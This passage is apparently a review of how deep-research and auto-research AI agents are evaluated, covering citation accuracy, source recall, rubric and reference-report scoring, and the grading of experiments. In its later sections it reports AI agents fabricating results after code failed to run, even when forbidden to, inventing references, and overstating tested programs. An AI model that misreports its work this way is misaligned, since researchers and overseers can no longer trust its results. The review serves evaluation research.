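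*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues) separates misplaced citations from missing evidence by testing every statement against every source the system lists. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79%, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Perplexity's figures were 58% and 97.5%. Both of these can hold only if nearly all of Perplexity's accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge put more than three-quarters of Perplexity's statements in that category, so the result depends heavily on how the judge classified relevance. The audit also excludes the roughly 15% of pages it could not open, so an invented link may not lower a system's accuracy.

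### Survey reference lists as an answer key

None of these measures shows which sources an agent missed. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, use published literature surveys as an answer key. They collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys and had a model write research questions to which each survey would be an ideal answer. The benchmark uses 100 of these questions. Agents must not cite the survey or anything published after its cutoff date. A model opens each link in the agent's report and, if it leads to a scholarly article, extracts the title. The benchmark then compares these titles with the survey's reference list.

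Precision here is the share of the agent's references that appear in the survey, and recall is the share of the survey's references that the agent found. OpenAI's agent cited about 10 sources per report, with a precision of 38.5% and a recall of 3.3%. Google's cited about 32, with a precision of 14.5% and a recall of 3.6%. On average, each agent therefore found only four or five of the survey's papers.

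Recall is very low partly because the surveys cite an average of 153 papers. An agent that cited ten papers, all of them among the survey's citations, would have a recall of only about 6.5%. Many of the 153 also support the same points, so recall is a secondary measure in the benchmark.

This approach can penalise a good review for citing different papers from the survey it is compared with. Survey authors choose among several papers that make the same point, and they may favour work they know well. An agent that picks an equally good alternative loses both precision and recall. Measuring the overlap between two expert surveys of the same topic would provide a useful baseline. If experts shared only 40% of their references, a precision of 38.5% would be impressive. The published results cover only AI systems, so they are more useful for comparing agents than for judging any one of them. Even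 those comparisons may favour agents that choose famous papers, which most surveys cite.

*ReportBench* also shows that finding sources and using them are separate skills. OpenAI's agent ran on a model called o3. When the researchers gave o3 ordinary search tools and up to five tool calls, it found references similar in quality to the agent's, with a precision of 30% and a recall of 3.1%. But only 31% of o3's cited statements matched their sources, compared with 79% for the agent.

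### Searching or confirming

An agent can cite its sources perfectly without having learned anything from them. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) investigated this with BrowseComp, 1,266 questions whose short answers normally take a long search to find.

Without tools, and with four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they scored 73.0% and 69.8%. Their final scores were close, but search had added 28.5 percentage points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

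Next, the researchers let agents search a fixed library from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only superficially relevant. The six models tested averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they searched this library. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they don't find confirmation. Differences in the instructions may explain part of the drop. The prompt for the test without tools told models to make their best guess, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A careful researcher who finds no evidence for a hunch might also abandon it.

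The traces give more direct evidence. For each query, the researchers checked whether its key information first appeared in a search result or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it only 25% to 32% of the time.

Evidence counted as "used" if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so the measure misses evidence that an agent used later or without mentioning it. Searching from a hunch is normal research practice, but testing a hunch requires paying attention to the search results, and these agents often showed no sign of doing so.

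An agent can therefore answer correctly without having researched the question. Suppose it has to identify an obscure film from a description. It remembers the title, searches for it, then opens and cites the first page that matches. The answer is right and the page supports it, so precision and recall are both 100%. But this method works only when the agent already remembers the answer, so the result doesn't show whether it could find a film it didn't know.

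To test that situation, the researchers wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp results. People solved 30% and 31% of the two sets, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research.

The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last place to sixth. But the two rankings had a correlation of 0.74, so BrowseComp scores still give some indication of search ability. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which also uses recent facts, had similar results. Models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

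### Reliability, contrary evidence and stopping too early

Citation measures test whether a page supports a claim, not whether the page is right. FACT, for example, would count a citation to a misleading document as effective if the document supported the claim. In *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4 lost 48 points of accuracy when its document collection contained misleading evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for false conclusions and counted how often agents' reports endorsed those conclusions. The rate depended substantially on how authoritative the source appeared and on its style of presentation, but little on its rank in the search results.

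Website ratings are a partial remedy. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a score based mainly on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 sites. The score leaves out unrated sites, and a rating for a whole site cannot distinguish a strong trial from a weak one in the same journal.

An agent can also cite accurately while ignoring one side of a dispute. Venkit and colleagues call an answer to a debate question one-sided if it has no statements in favour or no statements against. Five deep research products gave one-sided answers 55% to 95% of the time, while a sixth gave none. This measure applies to the report rather than the search, and a report can pass with one token sentence for the other side.

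The trace can show at what stage an agent misses or fails to use contrary evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a hypothesis before they searched and tracked what each one did with evidence against it. A wrong hypothesis reduced accuracy by up to 43.5 points. Some models' searches rarely retrieved the contrary evidence, one model tended not to open it, and others opened it but still failed. Instructions to look at both sides did not reliably help, because agents that opened more contrary evidence were not necessarily more accurate. A score that only counted opened pages would therefore miss failures that occur after an agent opens the evidence.

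Stopping too early is even harder to detect. If the school agent had stopped after finding Studies A and C, it would have reported an average gain of 4 points instead of 2.7. Every citation would still support its claim, and missing Study B would not lower precision or recall.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) treats the pages an agent opens as a sample from a larger pool and estimates what the whole pool supports. When tested on an open-source agent, the method had 60% less error than a simple average of the opened pages, and it helped most when searches were short. But it requires a defined pool of documents, and on the open web nobody has a complete list of the pages an agent should have considered.

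## Measuring how well an agent combines what it found

An agent that has found good sources still has to combine them into a report that covers the question, explains disagreements and draws a conclusion the evidence supports. There is no single correct report, so benchmarks score a report by comparing it with another one or by checking it against a list of criteria. RACE, the half of DeepResearch Bench that grades report quality, does both.

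### Scoring beside a reference report

RACE grades four qualities. Comprehensiveness means leaving out nothing important, and insight means analysing causes, effects and trends. Instruction following means answering the question the user asked. Readability covers structure and language. For each task, the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes weights for these qualities several times, and the software averages them. The judge then writes task-specific criteria for each quality and weights those as well.

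Next, the judge reads the agent's report together with a reference report on the same question and marks both on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because their judge gave nearly every report a high mark when it read them one at a time. The score is a ratio:

score = agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total).

The table below applies this to an invented report on school start times, with marks out of 10 and two possible references.

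| Quality | Weight | School report | Strong reference | Weak reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Insight | 0.4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Instruction following | 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Readability | 0.1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 6.5 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

With the same marks, the school report scores 6.5 / (6.5 + 7.7) = 45.8% against the strong reference and 6.5 / (6.5 + 5.5) = 54.2% against the weak one. A score of 50% means the report ties with the reference. Even a report with 10 for every quality would score only 56.5% against the strong reference, so RACE scores are not marks out of 100.

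The ratio also makes the differences between agents look smaller. Google's agent scored 48.9% in spring 2025 and xAI's Grok scored 40.2%, a gap of 8.7 points. These scores mean that Google's agent earned about 96% of the reference's marks and Grok about 67%.

If the judge's marks for the agents stay fixed, a new reference report can't change the agents' order on a single task, but it can change their order over 100 tasks because each reference affects how many points a difference in marks is worth on its task. The marks may also change, since the judge reads the agent's report alongside the reference, and a strong reference could make the agent's report look worse.

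Du and colleagues took their reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's agent. That agent's score of 48.9% is therefore close to the tie expected when a system is compared with its own earlier work. The score doesn't show how good the reference reports are, and agents that organize a report differently from Google's may lose marks for it.

The reference does seem to help, though. On 50 tasks that experts had also graded, RACE preferred the same report as the experts in 71.3% of pairs. Agreement fell to 66.6% without the reference and to 68.3% when every task had the same criteria. Removing all the weights, the most elaborate part of the procedure, lowered it only to 71.1%.

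The four research agents differed most on insight, where their scores ranged from 35.4% to 48.5%. Their instruction-following scores were all within three points of each other.

### Adding up criteria

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each report against a list of criteria, without a reference report. People wrote all 101 questions and 2,593 criteria in the benchmark, with 20 to 43 criteria per question. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are essential, and negative weights penalize mistakes such as false statements or irrelevant material. The judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully, partly or not at all, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The score is the weighted sum divided by the sum of the positive weights.

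For the school question, four criteria might be:

- reports the result of each study (+5)
- explains why the studies disagree (+4)
- says what each study measured (+3)
- averages results that are not comparable (−3).

If a report meets the first, fails the second, partly meets the third and makes the mistake in the fourth, it scores (5 + 0 + 1.5 − 3) / 12 = 29%. Without partial credit, it scores (5 + 0 + 0 − 3) / 12 = 17%.

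Google's agent scored 67.7% on the benchmark, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without partial credit, the scores were 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. Sharma and colleagues point out that a report can score 60% because it lacks something essential or because it lacks only optional refinements, so the total needs to be read alongside the results for essential criteria.

*ResearchRubrics* also takes the scores as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations", partly because leading agents score below 50% on DeepResearch Bench. The two scores aren't comparable, because 50% on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, means a tie with a report by Google's agent. A score of 67.7% on *ResearchRubrics* does leave room for improvement, but it is hard to say how much without scores for human researchers on the same criteria.

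### Breadth, depth and lopsided reports

If a report's score is just the number of criteria it meets, a report that gives one sentence to every part of a topic may score the same as one that explores a single part thoroughly. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to tell such reports apart by arranging the criteria in a tree.

Each task is built from a tree of Wikipedia links that starts at one article and extends up to three steps. For example, a tree that starts at school start times might lead to sleep deprivation, then the body clock, then melatonin. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, chooses which links to keep and picks ten branches for each task. It then writes a research question about the branches' broader themes and one criterion per link, such as whether the report explains how sleep deprivation relates to the body clock. The agent sees only the question.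 The benchmark has 144 tasks and 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per task.

Breadth is the average coverage of the ten branches, weighted equally. Within a branch, the first link counts for 60% and everything below it for 40%. The best-covered branch supplies about half of the depth score, the next about a quarter, and so on. A first link with nothing below it earns 25% of its branch's depth credit. A gap in a chain reduces the credit for everything beyond it by a quarter.

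Overall coverage on a task is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth). These invented reports show its effect.

| Report | Breadth | Depth | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers one branch fully and ignores nine | 10 | 50 | 30 | 22.4 |
| Covers the first link of all ten branches and nothing deeper | 60 | 25 | 42.5 | 38.7 |
| Covers every branch moderately | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

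The geometric mean ranks the even report first, while a plain average would rank the shallow overview first. Because the geometric mean multiplies the scores, a low score lowers the result more than a high score can raise it, and a 0 on either score makes the total 0.

Using the geometric mean instead of a plain average made little difference. Perplexity's agent had the largest gap between breadth and depth of the 16 agents, at 14 points, and the geometric mean lowered its score by only about one point. Plain averages would swap only one pair in the ranking, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, whose published scores differ by 0.14 points. The tree may matter more, since the full formula matched experts' rankings of 72 reports more closely than a simple count of criteria met did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.75 instead of 0.51.

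Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 57.04%, with 53.09% for breadth and 61.91% for depth. Its reports averaged 5,273 words, or about 17 words per criterion. A report that covered all 306 links would probably be bad, since a good writer would leave many of them out. The scores are therefore better for comparing agents than for measuring how far any agent is from ideal.

Covering more material also takes more words. When Huang and colleagues asked for reports of 1,200 words on 24 of the tasks, Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports by nearly half and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. But longer reports didn't always score higher. Grok 4.5 came second overall with reports of about 1,700 words, while Perplexity's agent wrote about 9,000 words and came sixth.

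### Who decides what belongs in a report

Several benchmarks split the work of writing grading criteria between people and a model. For *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 drafted a checklist for each of 100 tasks, and experts corrected the drafts in several rounds. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) uses a model to extract criteria from investigative articles by experts, and people review the criteria.

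| Source of the criteria | Benchmark | Reported effort | Criteria per task | Whose idea of a good report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write them | *ResearchRubrics* | Over 2,800 hours for the whole benchmark | 26 | Three writers per question |
| Experts correct a model's draft | *LiveResearchBench* | Over 1,500 hours for the whole benchmark | 9 in a published example | GPT-5's, as amended |
| A model extracts them from expert articles | *DeepResearch Bench II* | Over 400 hours of review | 71 | The article's author |
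| A model writes them alone | RACE | $0.13 per query to run the judge | 25 | The judge's |
| A model derives them from a knowledge base | *DRBench Pro* | Mostly model use | 306 | Wikipedia's editors and Claude Opus 4.8 |

People's time is the main expense. *ResearchRubrics* took more than an hour per criterion, though that includes writing the questions. Reviewers for *DeepResearch Bench II* spent about two and a half minutes on each criterion. At the *ResearchRubrics* rate, 44,102 criteria would take more than 47,000 hours, so a benchmark as detailed as *DRBench Pro* is practical only if a model does most of the writing.

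Criteria written by people can include what a knowledgeable reader would expect without asking. For example, a question about a medical treatment might have a criterion for side effects. Such unstated requirements make up 39% of *ResearchRubrics*. The experts Sharma and colleagues used had a strong scientific or technical background and skill in designing tasks. They knew the subjects they worked on but were not necessarily specialists in them, so a historian might want different things from a report on a historical question.

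Sharma and colleagues object that a benchmark becomes circular when a model writes both the criteria and the reference report. RACE is even more circular, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also applies the criteria it writes, and an agent built on it supplied the reference reports. If that model overvalues long sections on future trends, it can write criteria that require them and then give higher scores to reports that include them. Having people review a model's draft criteria reduces this risk, but Sharma and colleagues suspect that reviewers stay too close to the draft.

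They also had a model rewrite and expand criteria that people had written. For reports by Google's agent, this lowered the judge's agreement with human graders from 0.76 to 0.56 on macro F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on each type of verdict and has a maximum of 1. If the human graders marked the original wording, part of the fall may be due to changes in meaning, which would lower agreement even if the new criteria were reasonable. Adding a few short examples to a criterion raised agreement from 0.73 to 0.76.

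When criteria come from a knowledge base, each one has a documented source, and the benchmark's builders have less influence over it. But a link in Wikipedia shows only that two subjects are related, which is a weak reason for a report to discuss them. About 80% of the criteria in *DRBench Pro* come from links three steps away from the starting article.

Taking the criteria from Wikipedia may also favour agents that rely on it. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% when it could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two versions explored the topic, and the second did use a different research procedure. But it also searched the encyclopedia the criteria came from, so the result can't show which procedure would produce the better report for a reader.

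Scores also depend on which model builds the tree. Claude Opus 4.8 built the benchmark that Claude Opus 5 leads, so Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. Claude Opus 5 still came first of the four agents they tried, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to tell whether the lead shrank because of favouritism or chance. The agents' scores all fell by 12 to 18 points, which is clearer evidence that a percentage score is meaningful only relative to the criteria used to produce it.

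### Why coverage is easier to grade than synthesis

All these methods work best for checking whether a report contains something. For one item in *LiveResearchBench*, the judge checks whether a report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025, which only requires finding two figures. Synthesis means relating the findings to one another and drawing a conclusion from them. To grade it, a judge has to work out what the evidence supports and compare that with the report's conclusion.

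*LiveResearchBench* grades coverage with a checklist and depth of analysis by comparing pairs of reports. It first tried a single rating on a fixed scale, but the ratings agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Once a judge had rated a report as good overall, it rarely checked the details for errors.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar difference within one rubric. Their judges disagreed with human graders 25% to 45% more often on synthesis criteria than on criteria that check an explicit request. Agents also did worse on synthesis. Synthesis criteria make up 16% of all criteria, but they account for 26% to 29% of an agent's failures in the average task that includes any. Part of that gap arises because the failure figure excludes tasks with no synthesis criteria.

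A report can pass a checklist and still reason badly. The rubric and report below are invented.

| Criterion | What the report says | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives results from at least three studies | Marks rose by 3 points in Study A and did not change in Study B. Pupils in Study C slept longer | Study C did not measure marks |
| Acknowledges that the studies disagree | The studies disagree, but two of the three found a benefit | It counts studies instead of noticing that A's school opened an hour later and B's only ten minutes later |
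| Mentions a limitation of the evidence | Study A's school also hired new teachers that year | It never considers whether the teachers caused the rise |
| Discusses practical costs | Later buses would cost more | The point gets one sentence and has no effect on the conclusion |
| Makes a clear recommendation that refers to the evidence | An hour added 3 points, so schools should open two hours later and gain 6 | One school's result cannot support this |

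The report meets all five criteria and scores 100%, but a school that followed its advice would be relying on a single uncertain result and applying it to a case nobody had studied. Even if the judge detected every fault, it would have nowhere to record them. A citation check would also pass the first four rows as long as each sentence matched its source.

Better criteria would catch some of this. The writer could add one that rewards explaining the conflict between Studies A and B, or one that deducts points for treating sleep as evidence about marks. But such criteria only catch mistakes the writer foresees, and agents can make many others. A general criterion, such as "the conclusions follow from the evidence", covers them all but leaves the judge to do the reasoning, with little more guidance than it would have for a single overall rating.

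The same problem arises with emphasis. A report can meet the criterion on costs whether it gives buses one clause or half its length, and only someone with a view of the whole question can say how much space they deserve. A judge that compares two reports, as *LiveResearchBench* does for depth, can weigh such things without a list made in advance. But its verdict is harder to check, because it may have preferred the better argument or the more confident writing.

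A high coverage score doesn't show that an agent synthesizes well. *LiveResearchBench* reports that OpenAI's agent scored 85.0% for coverage, but concludes from its full results that most systems mainly collect information and struggle to produce well-reasoned reports.

### Where the leading agents stand

The published scores come from different dates and judges, and some come from the companies that built the agents. Sharma and colleagues tested the agents in *ResearchRubrics* in 2025 and released the results that November. Wizwand's *Report Synthesis on DeepResearch Bench (DRB)* (2026) collects later RACE scores from other sources. It lists Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't name the judge.

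*DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's benchmark, takes its tasks from requests to the company's own research product and uses criteria designed by experts. Perplexity's agent came first in the original results. Steel, a software company that tracks benchmarks, lists higher scores since then, mostly from companies that tested their own models.

| Benchmark | Results from | Judge | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
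| RACE | Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's agent 48.9%, OpenAI's 47.0%, Perplexity's 42.3% |
| RACE, listed by Wizwand | May 2026 | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.5 50.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 49.6% |
| *LiveResearchBench*, coverage only | 2025 | Average of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 | Grok 4's agent 86.3%, OpenAI's 85.0%, Google's 75.8% |
| *ResearchRubrics*, with partial credit | November 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's agent 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4%, Perplexity's 56.6% |
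| *DRACO*, original results | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Perplexity's agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, 70.5% |
| *DRACO*, companies' own tests | Undated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 77.7%, MiniMax M3 73.2% |
| *DRBench Pro* | October 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 5 57.0%, Grok 4.5 51.0%, OpenAI's o3 agent 49.5% |

The two sets of *DRACO* scores aren't directly comparable, because the judge changed along with the agents, and Anthropic graded Claude Opus 4.7 with its own previous model. The set-up may matter even more. Steel lists 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, its highest entry, but 65.3% for Claude Fable 5 in a test that another company, OpenRouter, ran. That is below the older Claude Opus 4.7's score, which suggests that the research software, the judge or the budget accounts for much of the difference.

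RACE's judge has also changed. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) ran the official grading software with GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Papers also still use old scores. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a September paper on training research agents, describes its agent as competitive with commercial systems. Its RACE scores for those systems date from spring 2025, so it compares its agent with products as they were well over a year earlier.

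The ranking of the agents also depends on the criteria. Google's agent ranks first and OpenAI's second on RACE and *ResearchRubrics*, but *Dr.Credit* reproduces ResearchQA scores of 79.2% for OpenAI's agent, 75.3% for Perplexity's and 68.5% for Google's. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ResearchQA takes many of its criteria from published literature surveys. The products may have changed between tests, but a long report that suits a general reader can also lack findings that survey authors considered essential.

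## Measuring rigour when agents run experiments

A reader who doubts a claim in a literature report can open the source it cites. An experiment is harder to check because the agent itself produced the files that serve as evidence, and a polished paper can describe work that never took place. Graders therefore need to compare the paper with those files and with the trace of the agent's actions.

### Five things to check

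In the invented run below, an agent tests whether training on easy pictures first makes an image classifier more accurate. A baseline is an existing method that the new one has to beat.

| Check | What the grader compares | A failure in the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| The results match the files | Numbers in the paper and in the results file | The paper reports a gain of 1.5 points, the file 0.5 |
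| The experiment matches the plan | The plan, the code and the paper | The plan names three sets of pictures, but the code loads one |
| The agent ran the baselines | Methods in the paper and in the logs | The paper gives a score for a rival method that no script runs |
| The sample is large enough | The amount of data and the size of the claimed gain | The agent trained each classifier only once |
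| Contrary evidence changes the conclusion | Results in the trace and what the agent did next | Accuracy fell on night-time pictures, but the paper recommends the method for all pictures |

Software can compare the numbers in a paper with those in a results file, but the other checks need more judgement. One is whether an experiment included enough runs. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same method give slightly different results. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, and a gain of 0.5 could easily be luck. With n runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n). The agent would need 32 runs of each to bring this down to 0.25, half the size of the gain. Few researchers would run that many, so a grader has to know what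 is reasonable in the field.

Graders usually need the trace to check how an agent handled contrary evidence, because the agent can leave an unwelcome result out of both its paper and its results file.

### Grading the manuscript alone

Many papers reach reviewers without any of these files. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a reviewer can miss without them. Their system, ResearchArena, gives a coding agent a computer science topic and short guidelines, then leaves it to choose an idea, run the experiments and write a paper. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

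The first reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript and scores it from 0 to 10. For comparison, it also scored 200 papers that people had submitted in 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Zhang and colleagues then read its reviews and sorted them by whether the wording recommended acceptance.

| Papers | Number | Average score | Reviews recommending acceptance |
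|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

Claude Code's papers score between the rejected and accepted human papers. But those two groups are only 0.25 points apart, and with 39 papers, chance could explain the difference between Claude Code's papers and either group. The reviewer's scores also vary so widely that a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

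The conference's human reviewers separated the same two groups by 1.52 points. They had an advantage, since the conference partly used their scores to decide which papers to accept. A fairer comparison would use human reviewers who had no part in the decision. Even so, a difference of 0.25 is very small.

Claude Code's papers did less well in the reviewer's written recommendations than in its scores. The reviewer recommended accepting 41% of them, compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. Average scores alone would not have shown this.

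### Adding the code and logs

In the second round, the three agents reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Their guidelines required them to compare every number in each paper's tables with the results file, check that the logs showed real training runs, and look up the references online. They had to reject any paper whose numbers did not match.

Average scores fell from 5.45 to 4.60 for Claude Code, from 4.93 to 4.51 for Codex and from 4.24 to 3.38 for Kimi Code. The best paper averaged 6, below the acceptance threshold of 8. One of Kimi Code's papers, on privacy, had scored 5.3 on the manuscript alone, but all three reviewers with access to the files gave it 0.

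The files may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers, their instructions and the scoring scale also changed. The new reviewers differed greatly in severity. Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, every agent's average would have risen instead of falling. To isolate the effect of the files, one reviewer could score the same papers with and without them.

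The manual inspection is better evidence. Two of the study's authors worked together to examine each paper, its files and all its reviews, looking mainly for faults they could confirm from the files.

| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
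| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Departures from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The categories are fairly broad. A mismatch could be an invented result or a setting that differs between the paper and the code. The faulty references include real papers cited with the wrong authors or publication details. An experiment counted as underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset where several would be normal, or if the paper described itself as a pilot study. A departure from the plan could be a baseline that the agent promised but never ran.

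Codex was the most honest agent by these measures, but it also attempted the least, planning an average of 5.7 experiments per paper compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code. It often presented its work as a pilot. Small experiments are easier to finish and report accurately, so a benchmark that checked only whether results matched the files would favour agents that attempt very little. Kimi Code would do best if the benchmark rewarded ambitious plans, even though it often failed to carry out its own.

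More computing power didn't solve the problem. When Codex used much faster hardware to repeat the eight topics that needed graphics processors, its average score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. The guidelines may have contributed to the small samples, because the planning checklist calls for a fixed random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices), while the reviewers' guidelines call for results from several seeds.

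Access to the files also didn't guarantee that a reviewer would use them well. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 programs, but the files supported only 20. The reviewers who could see those files still gave the paper an average of 5.33, so at least one of them scored it 6 or higher, although the guidelines called for rejection when the code doesn't produce the claimed results. The reviewers did better with a Kimi Code paper on image recognition, whose code generated "results" by adding random variation to target scores written in advance. They gave that paper an average of 2.67.

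Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The people who made this judgement had also designed the study and read the model reviews, although some of the faults are easy to verify. They didn't inspect the code behind the human papers, so the study can't show how often published research has the same faults. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the fault rates may have changed.

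### Fabrication after a failed run

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found an even higher rate of fabrication in an earlier study, *MLR-Bench*, and looked for the cause. They took 201 research topics from machine learning workshops and had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

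The execution logs showed that fabricated results often followed code that had failed to run. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent generated plausible numbers and continued, even when its instructions explicitly prohibited fabrication. A grader looking for invented results could therefore start with runs whose logs contain errors the agent never fixed.

Ten experts who had reviewed for major conferences also read the papers. They caught some of the fabrications by noticing implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5. The model judges found more because they could inspect the code and logs. Experts who read only the paper are therefore a poor standard for this kind of check, since a judge that found every fabrication would disagree with them whenever the invented numbers looked reasonable.

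*MLR-Bench* compares its AI judges with human experts, two of whom rated each paper. The gaps between judge and expert ratings were not significantly larger than those between the two experts, but with so few papers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison also covers overall ratings for qualities such as clarity and soundness, not whether the judges found the right faults.

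A single quality rating would be misleading because when agents carried out whole projects, their papers averaged 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness.

### PaperBench and its tree of requirements

A more systematic approach is to list everything a sound experiment should contain and check each item against the files. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference. An agent is given a paper and must write code that reproduces its results, without looking at the original researchers' code.

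One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which is structured as a tree. The top of the tree is the whole replication. It branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller parts, until each requirement is specific enough to pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements. Every part has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the parts below it.

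There are three kinds of final requirement:

- code development, where the code appears to implement something correctly
- execution, where a particular experiment ran
- result match, where the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

The invented tree below has two contributions. The main comparison has a weight of 2. The ablation, which repeats the experiment with one component removed, has a weight of 1.

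| Contribution | Code development | Execution | Result match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Pass (weight 1) | Pass (weight 1) | Fail (weight 2) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Ablation | Pass (weight 1) | Fail (weight 1) | Fail (weight 1) | 1/3 = 33% |

The replication score is (2 × 50% + 1 × 33%) / 3 = 44%. The agent gets credit for useful work even though it reproduced neither finding.

Before grading, software copies the agent's code to a fresh machine and runs it again, so an agent can't earn marks with a results file that it typed itself. But the judge does not see the source code when it grades the result-match requirements, so a program that printed the published numbers might pass them, although it should fail the requirements for code and execution.

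The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each requirement separately. Its prompt contains the paper, the rubric and the ten files it ranked most relevant. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared its verdicts with their own. Its F1 score, averaged over the papers, was 0.83, against 0.49 for random verdicts. A larger model, o1, scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, against $66 for o3-mini. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt.

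At 83% accuracy, the judge was wrong about roughly one requirement in six. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert, and they had not tested it on submissions designed to fool it. Five papers is also a small sample of research styles, even if each contains many requirements.

The best agent in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while the best attempts by machine learning PhD graduates and students averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. The agents' code ran on the fresh machine for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that the agents rarely attempted the full experiments.

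Those results are from early 2025, and the scores that companies publish now can look far better. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code development requirements and never runs the code. The invented submission above would score 100% on it. In the original tests, o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so a high Code-Dev score is weak evidence that an agent can complete an experiment.

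Even the full benchmark leaves out much of what makes research rigorous. The published paper already provides the question, the baselines and the expected answer. Nobody can list the correct results of original research in advance, and each of these rubrics took several weeks to write.

### Requirements that come from the project

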